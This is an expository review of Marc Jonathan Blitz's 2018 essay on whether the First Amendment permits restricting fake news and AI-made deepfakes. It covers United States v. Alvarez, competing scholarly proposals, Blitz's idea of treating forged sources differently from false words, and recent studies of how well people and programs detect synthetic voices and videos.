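# Marc Jonathan Blitz's "Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News" (2018)

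## The essay and the Supreme Court decision it starts from

*Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (2018) is an essay by Marc Jonathan Blitz, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, on how far government in the United States may restrict false speech about public affairs. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits such restrictions by barring government from abridging the freedom of speech. Blitz writes mainly about fake news and deepfakes. Fake news means false reports about public affairs or public figures, spread mainly online and often made to look like journalism. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In 2018 "deepfake" still referred mostly to pornography with celebrities' faces added, and the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had only just proposed using the word more broadly.

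The essay came out of the Oklahoma Law Review's 2018 symposium *Falsehoods, Fake News, and the First Amendment*, where Blitz shared the opening panel with the constitutional scholars Erwin Chemerinsky and Jonathan Varat. He says early on that he has no definitive answer to when fake news or deepfakes lose First Amendment protection. He wants to weigh the answers that judges and scholars have given and to sketch another, which is that government may have more room to act against forged sources and recordings than against false words.

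Blitz's main example of fake news dates from September 30, 2016, a little over a month before the presidential election. The website of the Christian Times Newspaper reported that tens of thousands of fake ballots were stored in an Ohio warehouse, ready to be used to swing the state. A photograph supposedly showed the electrician who had found them, standing behind the boxes. The newspaper did not exist. A recent college graduate had built the site to make money, and the story played on a fear among Donald Trump's supporters that Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to steal the election. The photograph was real, but it came from the Birmingham Mail and showed a British election. Nothing in it contradicted the false caption.

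Blitz's other example is a Twitter account that a Russian organization, the Internet Research Agency, falsely presented as the Tennessee Republican Party's. The agency, which American prosecutors indicted in February 2018, used the account to spread false reports of voter fraud, misleading readers about who was speaking as well as about the facts.

### *United States v. Alvarez*

To find out whether government could punish either of these, Blitz turns to a case about a much smaller lie. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in Claremont, California, said at his first public meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor in 1987. Both claims were false. According to the opinions in the case, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, he had also claimed to have played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings, and he seems to have wanted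 respect rather than money or a job.

The medal claim was a federal crime under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which set a penalty of a fine, up to six months in prison, or both for falsely claiming to have received a military decoration. For the Medal of Honor, the maximum prison term was a year. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal on First Amendment grounds. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 416 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case. An appeals court reversed the conviction, and on June 28, 2012, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three that the Act was unconstitutional, though the six justices in the majority did not agree on why.

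Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote a plurality opinion for four of the Justices, meaning that no opinion had a majority and his had the most votes among the Justices who agreed on the result. He started from the rule that courts presume a law invalid if it restricts speech because of its content. The exceptions are the unprotected categories, kinds of speech that courts have long let government punish for its content. They include fraud, defamation, incitement, obscenity, true threats (serious expressions of an intent to commit violence) and speech that poses a grave and imminent threat, but not falsehood in general.

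The government had quoted earlier decisions in which the Court called false statements valueless. Kennedy replied that those remarks all came from cases about defamation, fraud or "some other legally cognizable harm", meaning harm that is already grounds for a lawsuit or prosecution. The Stolen Valor Act required no such harm. It applied to a lie told at any time, in any place, to any person, and if Congress could punish that, Kennedy saw no limit to the subjects on which it could punish lies.

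Kennedy then applied what he called exacting scrutiny, more commonly known as strict scrutiny, to the Act. Under this test, the hardest in constitutional law, a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Kennedy accepted that the interest in protecting the medal was "beyond question". But the government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's regard for military awards. It also hadn't shown why counterspeech, the answering of false speech with true speech, would fail. Counterspeech had worked fairly well against Alvarez. The press exposed him, people ridiculed him online, and a fellow board member called on him to resign. A public database of medal winners could expose other impostors without a prosecution.

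Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires a law to serve an important interest and fit it reasonably well. He thought that false statements about easily checked facts were less valuable than true ones and that government often had good reason to forbid them. But he found the Act too broad. It covered boasts in bars and talk within families, and prosecutors could enforce it selectively, for instance against a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero. He thought Congress could write a narrower law, perhaps one that required proof of specific harm.

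Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the Act. He thought false factual statements have no First Amendment value of their own, and that courts should protect them only where punishing them would also deter people from saying true things, an effect lawyers call chilling. Alvarez's lawyer had conceded at argument that the Act would chill no truthful speech. Alito also thought the harm was real, since more than 600 Virginians had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year. He considered the database unworkable because the Defense Department could list only the recipients of certain top honors awarded since 2001.

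Congress followed the suggestion to draft a narrower law. Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez* (2009, since updated) records that President Obama signed a new Stolen Valor Act in 2013. It punishes lies about military service only when the liar intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

### The common ground Blitz finds

Although the Justices wrote three opinions and applied three tests, Blitz argues that they agreed on two points relevant to fake news. First, government may punish lies that cause legally cognizable harm, such as the damage defamation does to a reputation or perjury does to a trial. Second, false statements on matters of public concern receive the same strong protection as other speech on those subjects. A matter of public concern is a subject of political, social or other interest to the community, and the Court has read the phrase broadly.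 Alvarez's boast divided the Court because it did no recognized harm and concerned only his own past, so neither point covered it.

The first point is plain in all three opinions, but the second has to be pieced together from them. Blitz relies on wording from Alito's dissent, which lists philosophy, religion, history, social science, the arts and "other matters of public concern". Breyer repeated most of the list but ended it with "and the like", and never said outright that every false statement about politics belongs on it. Kennedy protected false statements on any subject unless they caused legally cognizable harm, so he did not single out public matters. Still, it would be odd to read him as protecting a lie about a medal but not one about an election, so Blitz's inference is fair.

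Blitz finds in John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) a reason for the law to treat a fake concert ticket so differently from a fake news story. Locke held that people submit to government so that it will protect their lives, health and possessions. Government has no comparable authority over belief, and its business, he wrote, "is not to provide for the truth of opinions", even absurd ones. American law draws roughly the same line. Prosecutors charge people who sell counterfeit medicines or lie to building inspectors, but someone who spends years in a church or a political movement and comes to feel that its preachers misled her cannot ask the state to shut it down. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1945 that on matters of opinion "every person must be his own watchman for truth".

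Blitz admits that fake news fits awkwardly into this scheme. It can be exposed as fake, like a forged painting, but readers encounter it among the other doubtful claims about politics and religion that they have to sort through for themselves. Locke's line also doesn't cleanly separate protected from unprotected speech. Obscenity is unprotected although it doesn't obviously threaten anyone's property or safety, and a speech in favor of tariffs has full protection even though it can cost people a great deal of money.

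Blitz also distinguishes two reasons a court might leave some speech unprotected. The speech may do a kind of harm that government has a duty to prevent, or it may lack the value that free speech exists to serve. In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Court held that the First Amendment does not protect "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke immediate violence). It relied on the second reason, saying that such words have slight value as a step to truth. Fifty years later, in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, the Court moved toward the first reason. Justice Scalia wrote that fighting words can carry a message, and that government may act against the violence they threaten but may not use that power to suppress the message.

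The *Alvarez* opinions also differ over harm and value. Kennedy thought Alvarez's lie was protected because it caused no harm, Alito thought it was unprotected because it had no value, and Breyer weighed both. This split matters less for fake news about an election, because Alito's reason for withholding protection does not apply there. He too thought that laws against falsehood on such subjects would endanger true speech.

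That leaves the puzzle of why a statement anyone can show to be false should have protection merely because it concerns politics. Blitz takes his answer from Norton (2012), in *Lies and the Constitution*, and sets out three reasons:

- Some lies are useful. They can protect privacy or provoke a rebuttal that leaves the public better informed, and undercover reporters may need them to expose wrongdoing.
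- Punishing falsehood chills true speech, since people who fear a lawsuit over a mistake may say nothing. The boundary between fact and opinion is blurred as well. Blitz's example is the claim that serious crime is rising in American cities, which could be a checkable statement about recorded murders or a loose remark about how things feel.
- Government is dangerous when it has the power to decide what is true, even if the lies themselves are worthless.

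Blitz says that only the third reason won the explicit support of every Justice in *Alvarez*, and the opinions support his reading. Kennedy invoked the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Alito wrote that it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth", and Breyer worried that the government might selectively prosecute a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* calls this a negative theory of free speech, because it rests on distrust of government more than on any merit in the speech. A negative theory protects the worst lies as well as harmless ones, so it gives fake news strong protection.

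Election integrity is clearly a matter of public concern, so the story about the Ohio ballots starts with strong protection even though its author made it up. It would lose that protection if it did legally cognizable harm. If its author had accused a named official of printing the ballots, for instance, the official could sue for defamation. As a public figure, the official would have to prove that the author knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which should not be hard if the author invented it. Nobody has a case if the story blames no one in particular. Voters who believed it may have been angry or misled, but on Blitz's account that resembles the regret of the disappointed convert, for which the law offers no remedy.

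Kennedy said that government may restrict false claims made "to effect a fraud or secure moneys". Blitz does not pursue the question of whether this covers the Ohio story, whose author wanted to make money. But he wasn't cheating his readers out of money, and a rule that removed protection from any falsehood published for profit would affect a good part of the commercial press. Kennedy's example was a lie told to get a job offer, so he probably meant a more direct kind of gain.

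### What "only if" leaves out

Blitz states the lesson of *Alvarez* for fake news more strictly than the opinions support. He writes that government can proscribe false speech on a matter of public concern "only if it falls into a historically unprotected category" such as fraud or defamation. Under Kennedy's opinion, however, a law can also restrict protected speech if it passes strict scrutiny, the test he applied after finding that lies about medals belonged to no unprotected category.

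Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an act at all, and protection, which is whether it shields covered speech from a given law. If fake news falls outside every unprotected category, the First Amendment covers it, but a law against it could still be constitutional. Breyer's opinion supports this, since he said that laws against falsehood about history, religion and similar subjects had often called for strict scrutiny, which a law can survive. He also mentioned, without endorsing them, lower-court decisions upholding narrow laws in politics. One applied trademark law to a political organization's name, and another concerned campaign material that falsely described a candidate as the incumbent.

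Other scholars have also noticed that the decision leaves room to regulate some lies. Varat (2018), in *Truth, Courage, and Other Human Dispositions*, stresses that it took away little of the government's power to punish lies. He notes that the plurality left government free to come back with better evidence that a lie causes material harm, and left open what the Court would count as material. Norton states the general rule as one that bars government from regulating lies unless it satisfies strict scrutiny. She would allow more regulation of some lies about checkable facts within the speaker's own knowledge.

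This perhaps doesn't matter very much for Blitz in practice. Strict scrutiny is hard to survive, and the Stolen Valor Act failed it even though Kennedy fully accepted the interest behind the law. "Only if" is close to right as a prediction about most laws against fake news.

Strict scrutiny matters more for the structure of Blitz's argument. Without it, a legislature facing a new kind of deception would have to fit it into an existing unprotected category or persuade the Court to recognize another, and Kennedy insisted that a newly recognized category must rest on a long tradition of prohibition. Under strict scrutiny, the dispute is largely about evidence. A state defending a narrow law against knowingly false reports of ballot fraud would have to prove that such reports damage elections and that corrections come too late or reach too few people. The Ohio story offers some support, since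 the New York Times exposed the writer in January 2017, more than two months after the vote. A court would also want to know whether earlier denials had reached the people who believed the story, and whether election officials could have answered it themselves.

The same reasoning supports Blitz's case for treating forgeries differently, which is that people have fewer means of seeing through a fabricated recording than a false sentence. He is in effect arguing that counterspeech fails against forgeries, and Kennedy's test already takes such failure into account. A carefully drawn law against deceptive deepfakes might therefore survive under *Alvarez* as it stands, without the change in doctrine that Blitz goes on to suggest, though the government would have to prove its case for each such law.

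## Earlier proposals for restricting more lies, and why Blitz doubts them

Before setting out his own idea, Blitz considers other ways of letting government punish false speech about public affairs that does no legally cognizable harm. One draws on the *Alvarez* dissent and the others on legal scholarship, and he expects none of them to change much.

### Lies about the speaker

Blitz imagines Xavier Alvarez inventing his medal to win an argument about war. Alvarez tells an audience that, "having experienced the horrors of war", he understands better than most why American missile attacks in the Middle East are reckless. He is telling an ordinary lie about his own life to make a plainly political claim more convincing. A court could perhaps separate the two and let government punish the lie without restricting the opinion.

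Blitz thinks Alito's dissent might allow this. Alito wanted to stop the state from using its power to decide what is true for political ends, and he would probably not have treated the lie about the medal as a matter of public concern just because a political opinion followed it. Breyer would have weighed the harm of the lie against the harm of punishing it, and the government might win under that test. The same reasoning could apply to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter account, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party's before commenting on the election.

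The Supreme Court's definition of public concern makes the separation difficult. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a marine's father sued a church that had picketed his son's funeral. The Court admitted that the boundaries of public concern were "not well-defined", but it included any subject of legitimate news interest. Most fake news would easily qualify if it were true. The Court also considered the church's signs together, and held that a few signs aimed at the family would not change the overall subject of the protest. A false claim to a medal, made in a speech against war, might be protected for the same reason, although *Snyder* was not about a factual lie.

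Blitz's main objection is that the dissent does not clearly explain why it should be easier to punish a lie about one's own military service than a lie about a battle that never happened. He therefore prefers Kennedy's rule, which treats both lies alike unless they cause legally cognizable harm.

A fairly good answer is that people rarely make honest mistakes about whether they won the Medal of Honor, so a law against false claims to it would deter few truthful speakers, whereas soldiers, reporters and officials often disagree about what happened in a battle. The government, which would bring the prosecution, may also have reasons to deny that an operation with heavy losses took place.

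Blitz's argument is stronger if the worry is selective prosecution. A government that supports the missile attacks has a motive to investigate the war records of people who oppose them and to ignore impostors on its own side. The exception would also do little about fake news, because it could cover the name on the Tennessee account but not the false reports of voter fraud posted under that name.

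### Manipulative lies

David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues more broadly in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991) that the reasons for protecting speech are also reasons for leaving some lies unprotected. He thinks First Amendment law rests on a "persuasion principle", which bars government from suppressing speech on the ground that it might persuade people to do something government considers harmful.

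Persuasion deserves this protection, in his view, because it leads people to act "through a process that a rational person would value". Someone who hears an argument, thinks about it and acts on it is still pursuing her own ends. A liar gives her false information so that her reasoning will produce the result he wants, and she serves his ends while believing she serves her own. No rational person wants to act on false information, Strauss argues, so he considers lying a form of manipulation close to coercion. Varat's earlier article, *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006), notes that other autonomy-based theories of free speech also tend to support restrictions on deception that preserve the autonomy of the people deceived.

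Blitz tests the argument on a tweet with a false claim about immigrant crime rates. Its author knows the claim is false and wants readers to oppose legislation approving DACA, which shields from deportation some immigrants who came to the country as children. A reader who would have supported the legislation might instead write to her senator against it. On Strauss's account, the author has then used her. But the tweet names nobody who could sue for defamation, and it isn't fraud because its author takes nobody's money. On Blitz's reading, every Justice in *Alvarez* would protect it.

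How much Strauss's argument would change the law depends on what counts as manipulation. Blitz first considers people who pass on false stories they believe, as he thinks many who spread fake news on Twitter do. They mislead their readers as much as a liar would, but they are sincerely trying to persuade, and Strauss wants to protect that. Punishing them for carelessness would silence much ordinary political talk, so Blitz would limit the rule to knowing lies.

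He then asks what the liar must be trying to achieve. Some liars want a particular act, such as a payment or a vote, while others want to make readers angry or make a fringe ideology seem less strange. American prosecutors said the Internet Research Agency aimed to "sow discord in the U.S. political system". If trying to change a listener's attitudes is enough, virtually every lie is manipulative, including a boast told to win admiration. If the liar must be seeking a specific act, Blitz says, many of the lies will already count as fraud or cause some other harm the law recognizes, and Strauss's rule will add little to *Alvarez*.

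The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Fraud normally requires a loss of money or something else of value, so lying to get a vote usually isn't fraud. Yet Blitz says that lying to a voter to make her choose the other candidate is probably manipulation. If the tweet about immigrant crime ended by asking readers to phone their senators that night, it would seek a specific act and still not be fraud. Even a narrow version of Strauss's rule would therefore let the government punish many campaign lies that *Alvarez* protects.

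Blitz also cites Strauss in support of a narrow definition of manipulation, but the passage he relies on is about which statements count as factual, not which effects on a listener count as manipulation. Bambauer (2018), in *Snake Oil Speech*, quotes the full sentence, in which Strauss warns of problems if "the category of false statements of fact is not defined very narrowly".

A better objection, which the Justices made in *Alvarez*, is that someone has to decide what is false. Strauss predicts that letting government restrict false statements of fact "will do more good than harm". But to prosecute whoever wrote the tweet, government would have to establish the true crime rate among immigrants. It would have to choose whether to count arrests or convictions and which immigrants to include, while having its own position on the legislation. Strauss explains well why the tweet wrongs its readers,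 but that is no reason to trust prosecutors with these choices.

Alan Chen, a law professor who defends some protection for fake news, instead questions the focus on rational listeners. He argues that free speech doctrine should also limit the state's control over how people emotionally experience ideas, beliefs and even facts. That argument might justify protecting a rumor that people enjoy or find comforting, but it is less convincing for the tweet, whose readers presumably wanted accurate figures.

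Blitz also replies to Strauss that some manipulative lies are useful. He takes this point from the law professor David Han, who later gave his fullest account of it in *Free Speech and Public Self-Definition* (2024). Han argues that the First Amendment protects people's freedom to shape how others see them. Everyone does this, for instance by being sober with colleagues and rowdy with old friends. Sometimes it is deceptive. A lazy student may talk constantly about schoolwork so that her parents think she is ambitious, and someone who spends nearly all his time on the couch may fill a dating profile with photographs of himself outdoors. Han includes Alvarez's boast among these cases. He doesn't think any of this is mere deception, because a person may have no single true self to compare with the versions others see.

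Han's earlier work, which Blitz discusses, defended such lies most firmly when their intended effect was "purely psychological", meaning that the speaker wants to change what people think of him, not to make them act in ways that cause material harm. Blitz argues that people who dislike being deceived might still prefer a law that permits these lies, because they want to be free to tell them too. For a similar reason, they might accept the undercover reporting that Chen and Marceau (2015) describe in *High Value Lies, Ugly Truths, and the First Amendment*.

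This is an argument against a broad ban on manipulative lies, but it does not protect the author of the tweet, who lied about immigrants, not herself. It also conflicts with the proposal to make false claims to have won medals easier to punish, because if Han is right, a lie about oneself has a value that a lie about a battle lacks. Han finds growing support for his view in four Supreme Court decisions since 2021, including one on the privacy of charitable donors and one on a website designer who objected to making sites for same-sex weddings. None of the four was about a lie, so they give only limited support to a right to lie.

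### Speakers whom listeners must trust

A more limited proposal would place a duty of truthfulness on people whose claims listeners cannot easily check. Blitz starts with the legal scholar Robert Post, who notes that much of what people know comes from scientists, historians and other specialists. Free speech law lets people decide for themselves which opinions to accept, while scientists have to separate good work from bad. Post concludes that "expert knowledge requires exactly what normal First Amendment doctrine prohibits".

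The law deals with this by distinguishing between settings. A doctor must give her patient competent advice, but she is as free as anyone else when she writes a newspaper column. The government could not punish her for falsely claiming in that column that the evidence links vaccination to autism, though her colleagues might shun her. Post accepts this distinction. *Pseudoprofessional Advice* (2023) defends rules that tie licensed professionals' speech to the knowledge of their profession to prevent harm. A similar duty in public debate is harder to justify.

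Jane Bambauer, then a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues that government should sometimes be able to impose one. Blitz presents her proposal as one about experts, but it would apply to other speakers too. She thinks the law should pay more attention to risk and less to falsity alone. In the 1970s, for example, the Federal Trade Commission acted against the egg industry for advertising that no reliable evidence showed that eggs increased the risk of heart attacks. Later research has been kinder to the industry's position than to the commission's. To avoid such mistakes, Bambauer divides factual claims into three classes:

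- Accepted knowledge has enough evidence behind it to meet the high standards of the relevant experts. Her example is that the earth is warming and that humans have contributed to it.
- Anti-knowledge directly contradicts accepted knowledge, as a denial of that warming does.
- Contested knowledge lies in between, because the evidence is too thin or too mixed to settle the question. Estimates of how quickly the warming will accelerate belong here.

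Bambauer would fully protect contested claims in public debate. She would let government act against anti-knowledge only if the claim was likely to make listeners do something that put them or others at serious risk and the speaker had a sufficiently culpable state of mind. She assumes this would mean knowing the claim was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. She would exempt speakers who make clear they are departing from the standard view, and she suggests giving others time to correct or remove a claim before they face any penalty.

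One of the decisions she criticizes is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for the false statement in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* that a toxic mushroom was safe to eat. The court reasoned that the law on defective products did not cover the contents of a book. Yet courts have treated inaccurate maps as defective products when the errors physically harmed pilots, because a pilot uses a map more as an instrument than as a source of ideas. Someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom could use an encyclopedia in much the same way.

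Bambauer's conditions might not have changed the result in *Winter*, however, because a publisher that printed the mistake in good faith would lack the state of mind she requires. Her rule would matter more if the publisher learned of the mistake and kept selling the book.

Blitz sees how this could work for health claims, since bad advice about mushrooms can poison people. He doubts it would do much about false claims in politics or history, where someone who is misled may regret a vote or a protest but usually suffers no comparable injury. He allows for exceptions, such as a false report about an approaching tornado.

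Bambauer would largely agree, because she treats political speech separately. She argues that a political movement can draw attention to a real problem even if it gets its statistics wrong. She also argues that audiences tend to choose facts that suit their ideology, which limits the damage a lie can do. But she acknowledges that political lies can change policy, with sweeping consequences. Blitz's answer therefore does more to show that her proposal is narrow than that it is wrong.

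Blitz replies similarly to the idea that eyewitnesses, who also know things others cannot check, should have a duty to tell the truth. The law requires a witness to be truthful in court but not on a blog. He asks why the existing rules on perjury, fraud, defamation and lying to the police are not enough.

False voting instructions are a counterexample to Blitz's claim that political falsehoods seldom do concrete harm. Suppose a post tells people to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday, or says they can vote by text message. Its author knows this is false, and voters who believe it will predictably act on it. The post meets Bambauer's conditions if losing the chance to vote counts as serious harm. Blitz's comparison with the disappointed convert does not fit here, since a voter who arrives on Wednesday has lost her chance to vote rather than adopted an opinion she later regrets.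 The example also shows that a lie can be manipulative in Strauss's narrow sense without being fraud.

Blitz could reply that the harm is already legally cognizable because the law protects the right to vote. The Supreme Court gave that reply some support in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), where it said it did not doubt that states could ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The reply would preserve his view that the proposals add little to *Alvarez*, but only if legally cognizable harm includes more than the familiar injuries to property, reputation and the courts. The Ohio ballot story would still be protected, since it did not concern when, where or how to vote.

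## Blitz's proposal: treat forged sources differently from false words

Blitz's proposal starts from how people check what others tell them. A reader can judge an argument, including those in the *Alvarez* opinions, by thinking about its reasons, but she can't check most claims of fact that way. Someone in Oklahoma who wants to know the weather in New York has to phone a friend there, watch a forecast or open an app. She learns about Congress mostly from journalists and about DNA from scientists.

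Blitz thinks people can be Justice Jackson's watchmen for truth on factual matters only because they can rely on journalism, science and recordings for what they cannot see. He calls these sources a "knowledge ecosystem". Recordings have a special place in it because people tend to treat footage as a way of seeing the event for themselves, while they know that a witness may be mistaken or lying.

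Blitz worries more about forgery than ordinary lying because forgery can corrupt the sources people use to check claims. A reader who doubts a claim on Twitter can wait for several newspapers to report it or for footage to turn up, but she can't rely on those checks if someone has forged the newspaper page or the footage. Blitz says that people lack "the same repertoire of tools" for exposing a false source that they have for exposing a false claim.

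He therefore proposes adding to *Alvarez* that government should have more power over falsehoods that come with indicia of reliability than over false words. These indicia are features that lead an audience to trust a source without checking it, such as a newspaper's appearance or the look of camera footage. In some cases, Blitz writes, tricking the audience should "by itself be enough", so government would not have to prove that anyone lost money or suffered further harm. He puts this tentatively, as something judges and scholars should be open to.

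The proposal matters only for speech in public debate. A caller who imitates a grandchild's voice to get money, or an employer's voice to get a password, already breaks laws against fraud or criminal impersonation, and Blitz sees no First Amendment problem with punishing the caller. The harder case is someone who uses the same techniques to make fake news but takes nothing.

### The comparison with police impersonation

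Blitz argues that the First Amendment already works this way for people who pretend to be police officers. Kennedy accepted in *Alvarez* that laws may "prohibit impersonating a Government officer", even without proof of "actual financial or property loss". He was concerned about harm to the dignity and good repute of government. Blitz reasons that if damage to trust in officials can justify a law, damage to trust in recordings and newspapers might too.

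But Kennedy mentioned the impersonation laws to set them aside. According to the official summary of the case on FindLaw, they are "inapplicable here" to the extent that they involve fraud or speech integral to criminal conduct. The laws do show that the harm need not be financial, which is useful to Blitz, but not that harm to private sources of information counts.

The case for a rule against impersonating newspapers may be weaker than the case for one against impersonating police. Someone posing as a police officer can make a driver pull over or a householder open her door, because people have to obey real officers. A newspaper like the *Washington Post* has no such authority. It can also sue an imitator for trademark infringement, so it has some protection without a new rule.

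In *Alvarez*, the government argued that false claims to the Medal of Honor reduced the medal's value, much as Blitz argues that forgeries make footage less trustworthy. Justice Kennedy wanted evidence that the claims had this effect. Blitz could answer that Alvarez only spoke and did not forge a medal or a certificate. But in both cases the harm is spread over everyone who trusts the medal or the footage, and a court that followed Kennedy would probably ask for evidence of it again.

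The comparison works better when it comes to what a court has to decide. To convict someone of impersonating a police officer, a jury has to decide whether any police force employed him, but not whether what he said was true. Similarly, a court could find that the *Washington Post* never published a page reporting ballot stuffing in Ohio without ruling on whether the ballot stuffing happened. This removes much of the worry that the government would act as a Ministry of Truth.

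Blitz's proposal does less to remove the worry about footage. A government and its critics may be disagreeing about whether a video of soldiers firing on a crowd is genuine. A government that denied the shooting could prosecute whoever posted the video, and the outcome of the trial would depend on whether the shooting took place.

### The Ohio story told four ways

The story about fake ballots in an Ohio warehouse illustrates Blitz's proposal well, though he doesn't himself use one story to explain all of it. The versions below are hypothetical, except for the news site.

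- **A tweet** says the ballots are sitting in the warehouse. These are false words on a matter of public concern, so *Alvarez* protects them and Blitz would too, even if the writer claimed to have seen the boxes and described them in detail.
- **An invented news site** carries the story, as the Christian Times Newspaper did. It copies the general look of a newspaper but no particular newspaper's name or design. Blitz is unsure about this one. The look misleads readers about how the writer got the story, but a site's design is also part of its owner's expression, like the artwork on a book cover.
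- **A copied *Washington Post* page** carries the same words. Here the writer has forged the source, and under the proposal government could probably act without showing that the page hurt any reader.
- **Fabricated footage** shows a worker opening the boxes. If the worker is not a real person, nobody can sue for defamation, and *Alvarez* would seem to protect the video as it protects the tweet. This is the case Blitz's proposal fits best.

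The tweet and the footage make the same claim but support it differently. Blitz writes that people discussing public affairs may give any answer they like to the question "Why should I believe that?", including a false one, but have no right to answer it "by creating an illusion rather than an explanation".

Courts would then have to separate what a speaker says from the medium or source he uses to say it. Blitz admits, in the first of three caveats, that this may be hard. He imagines a man who has to prove that a riot took place but has no video, so he says he was there and gives a long, vivid and entirely invented account. The man is making up evidence just as a video forger does, yet the proposal would cover only the forger. Blitz defends the difference by pointing to how people perceive footage, though he concedes that some might object to giving that intuition constitutional weight.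 In *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020), he returned to the question of where to draw the line.

For the invented news site, Blitz suggests a more practical approach. Journalists could adopt certification standards that readers learn to look for, and government could then ban forging the certificate. Anyone would still be free to design a site that looks like a newspaper.

The picture that the Christian Times Newspaper published, a real photograph with a false caption, is harder to classify than any of these. If forgery means making or changing a recording, the proposal would not cover this case, because only the words of the caption were false. Yet the deception was as hard for readers to see as it would have been if someone had fabricated the photograph.

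A wider definition would cover the captioned picture. Blitz speaks of falsehood in the "purported source or vehicle" of speech, and the caption was false about where the picture came from. But the state would then be punishing a sentence about a photograph. It could easily go on to punish other false sentences about evidence, such as "I have seen the documents" or "a friend in the police told me", and very little protection for false words would remain.

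One reason to keep the narrow definition is that someone can find the original of a miscaptioned photograph, as the *New York Times* did with this one, whereas a fabricated video has no original. Blitz's argument depends on people lacking the tools to expose a forgery, and he can say they have one for the photograph but not for the video. But a careful liar could then avoid the law by using real pictures of the wrong event, which cost less to obtain than convincing fakes did in 2016.

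### Whether people will learn to distrust recordings

Much of what Blitz wrote about fabricated recordings in 2018 was a forecast. The writer David Brin had warned twenty years earlier that the era of photographic proof was about to end, and by 2017 journalists were reporting similar advances in sound and video. A Canadian company, Lyrebird, could copy a voice from about a minute of speech, but the copies still sounded artificial. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford could change a politician's lip movements on video, though not yet well enough to fool a careful viewer.

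A Lyrebird representative was not very troubled by this, saying that people already knew photographs could be fake and would come to see audio as less reliable too. Blitz takes this seriously as an objection to his proposal. If people learn to doubt recordings as they doubt words, they can wait for an expert to examine a suspicious video, and the law has no special reason to step in.

He replies that doubt has to end somewhere. People managed without recordings for most of history, but if they stop trusting recordings now, they will have to rely on verbal reports, which are even easier to fake. He fears a "war of all against all", in Thomas Hobbes's phrase, where any source of information might be false. He also suggests in a footnote that distrust doesn't necessarily make people careful. Conspiracy theorists who think the government staged mass shootings have already rejected journalism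 and recordings, and this may be why they are so ready to believe tweets and YouTube comments.

Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) provides a test of both positions. In an online game, 1,768 people listened to short clips and guessed whether each voice was real. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 voice-generating systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game that used 13 systems. But they accepted only 64.1% of the real voices as real, down from 72.7%.

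People have become more suspicious of recorded speech, as the Lyrebird representative predicted, but they do not catch more fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse than before at hearing the signs of a synthetic voice. That conclusion may be too generous, because people who call more clips fake should also catch more of the fakes. These players did not, which suggests that they had become worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Better fakes are a likely cause, since players caught only 61.3% of those made with commercial systems.

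This favors Blitz, though the game differed from real life in that the players chose to take part and knew that many of the clips were fake. At least some of the real recordings came from collections newer than the 2021 game, which may explain part of the fall. Practice helped a little. Players who had finished more than 15 rounds scored 71.0% overall, against 67.0% in the first five.

With video, people still seem inclined to believe what they see. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, from a podium or in a studio. Viewers called 52.6% of the clips from seven recent video generators fake, compared with 24% of the real clips, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But they took almost half of the fakes for real, and they had done much better on two other collections of deepfakes, where they caught 74.5%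 and 69.8%.

Expert help may not be as easy to get as the objection assumes. Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detection programs trained on an older set of face-manipulation videos. The best program rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and several programs scored close to that. Programs do better on some other material. Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5% of the voices correctly. University of Florida researchers (2026) found that programs were up to 97% accurate on still photographs of faces, where people did no better than chance, but that people beat the programs on video.

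Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, expect detection to eventually fail altogether, but they are not alarmed. They quote Blitz's phrase "informational anarchy" as an example of fears they consider exaggerated. They point out that courts have always had to deal with evidence that is easy to fake, because witnesses can lie. People can tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. For centuries judges barred many witnesses who had a stake in the result. In the 1840s legislatures began to drop those rules and let juries hear nearly everyone, relying on cross-examination and other evidence to bring out the truth.

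Courts came to treat photographs similarly. In 1881 New York's highest court compared a photograph to a painted portrait, which a jury could consider if testimony showed it was a good likeness. Diamantis and colleagues think the same approach will work for video. They imagine a woman filming her dog who happens to catch a car crash in the background. Few jurors would doubt the clip, even though AI could have produced it, because she has no interest in the lawsuit, still has the file on her phone, and testifies under oath. They expect the public to learn to ask about such details, as it learned not to believe everything on the internet.

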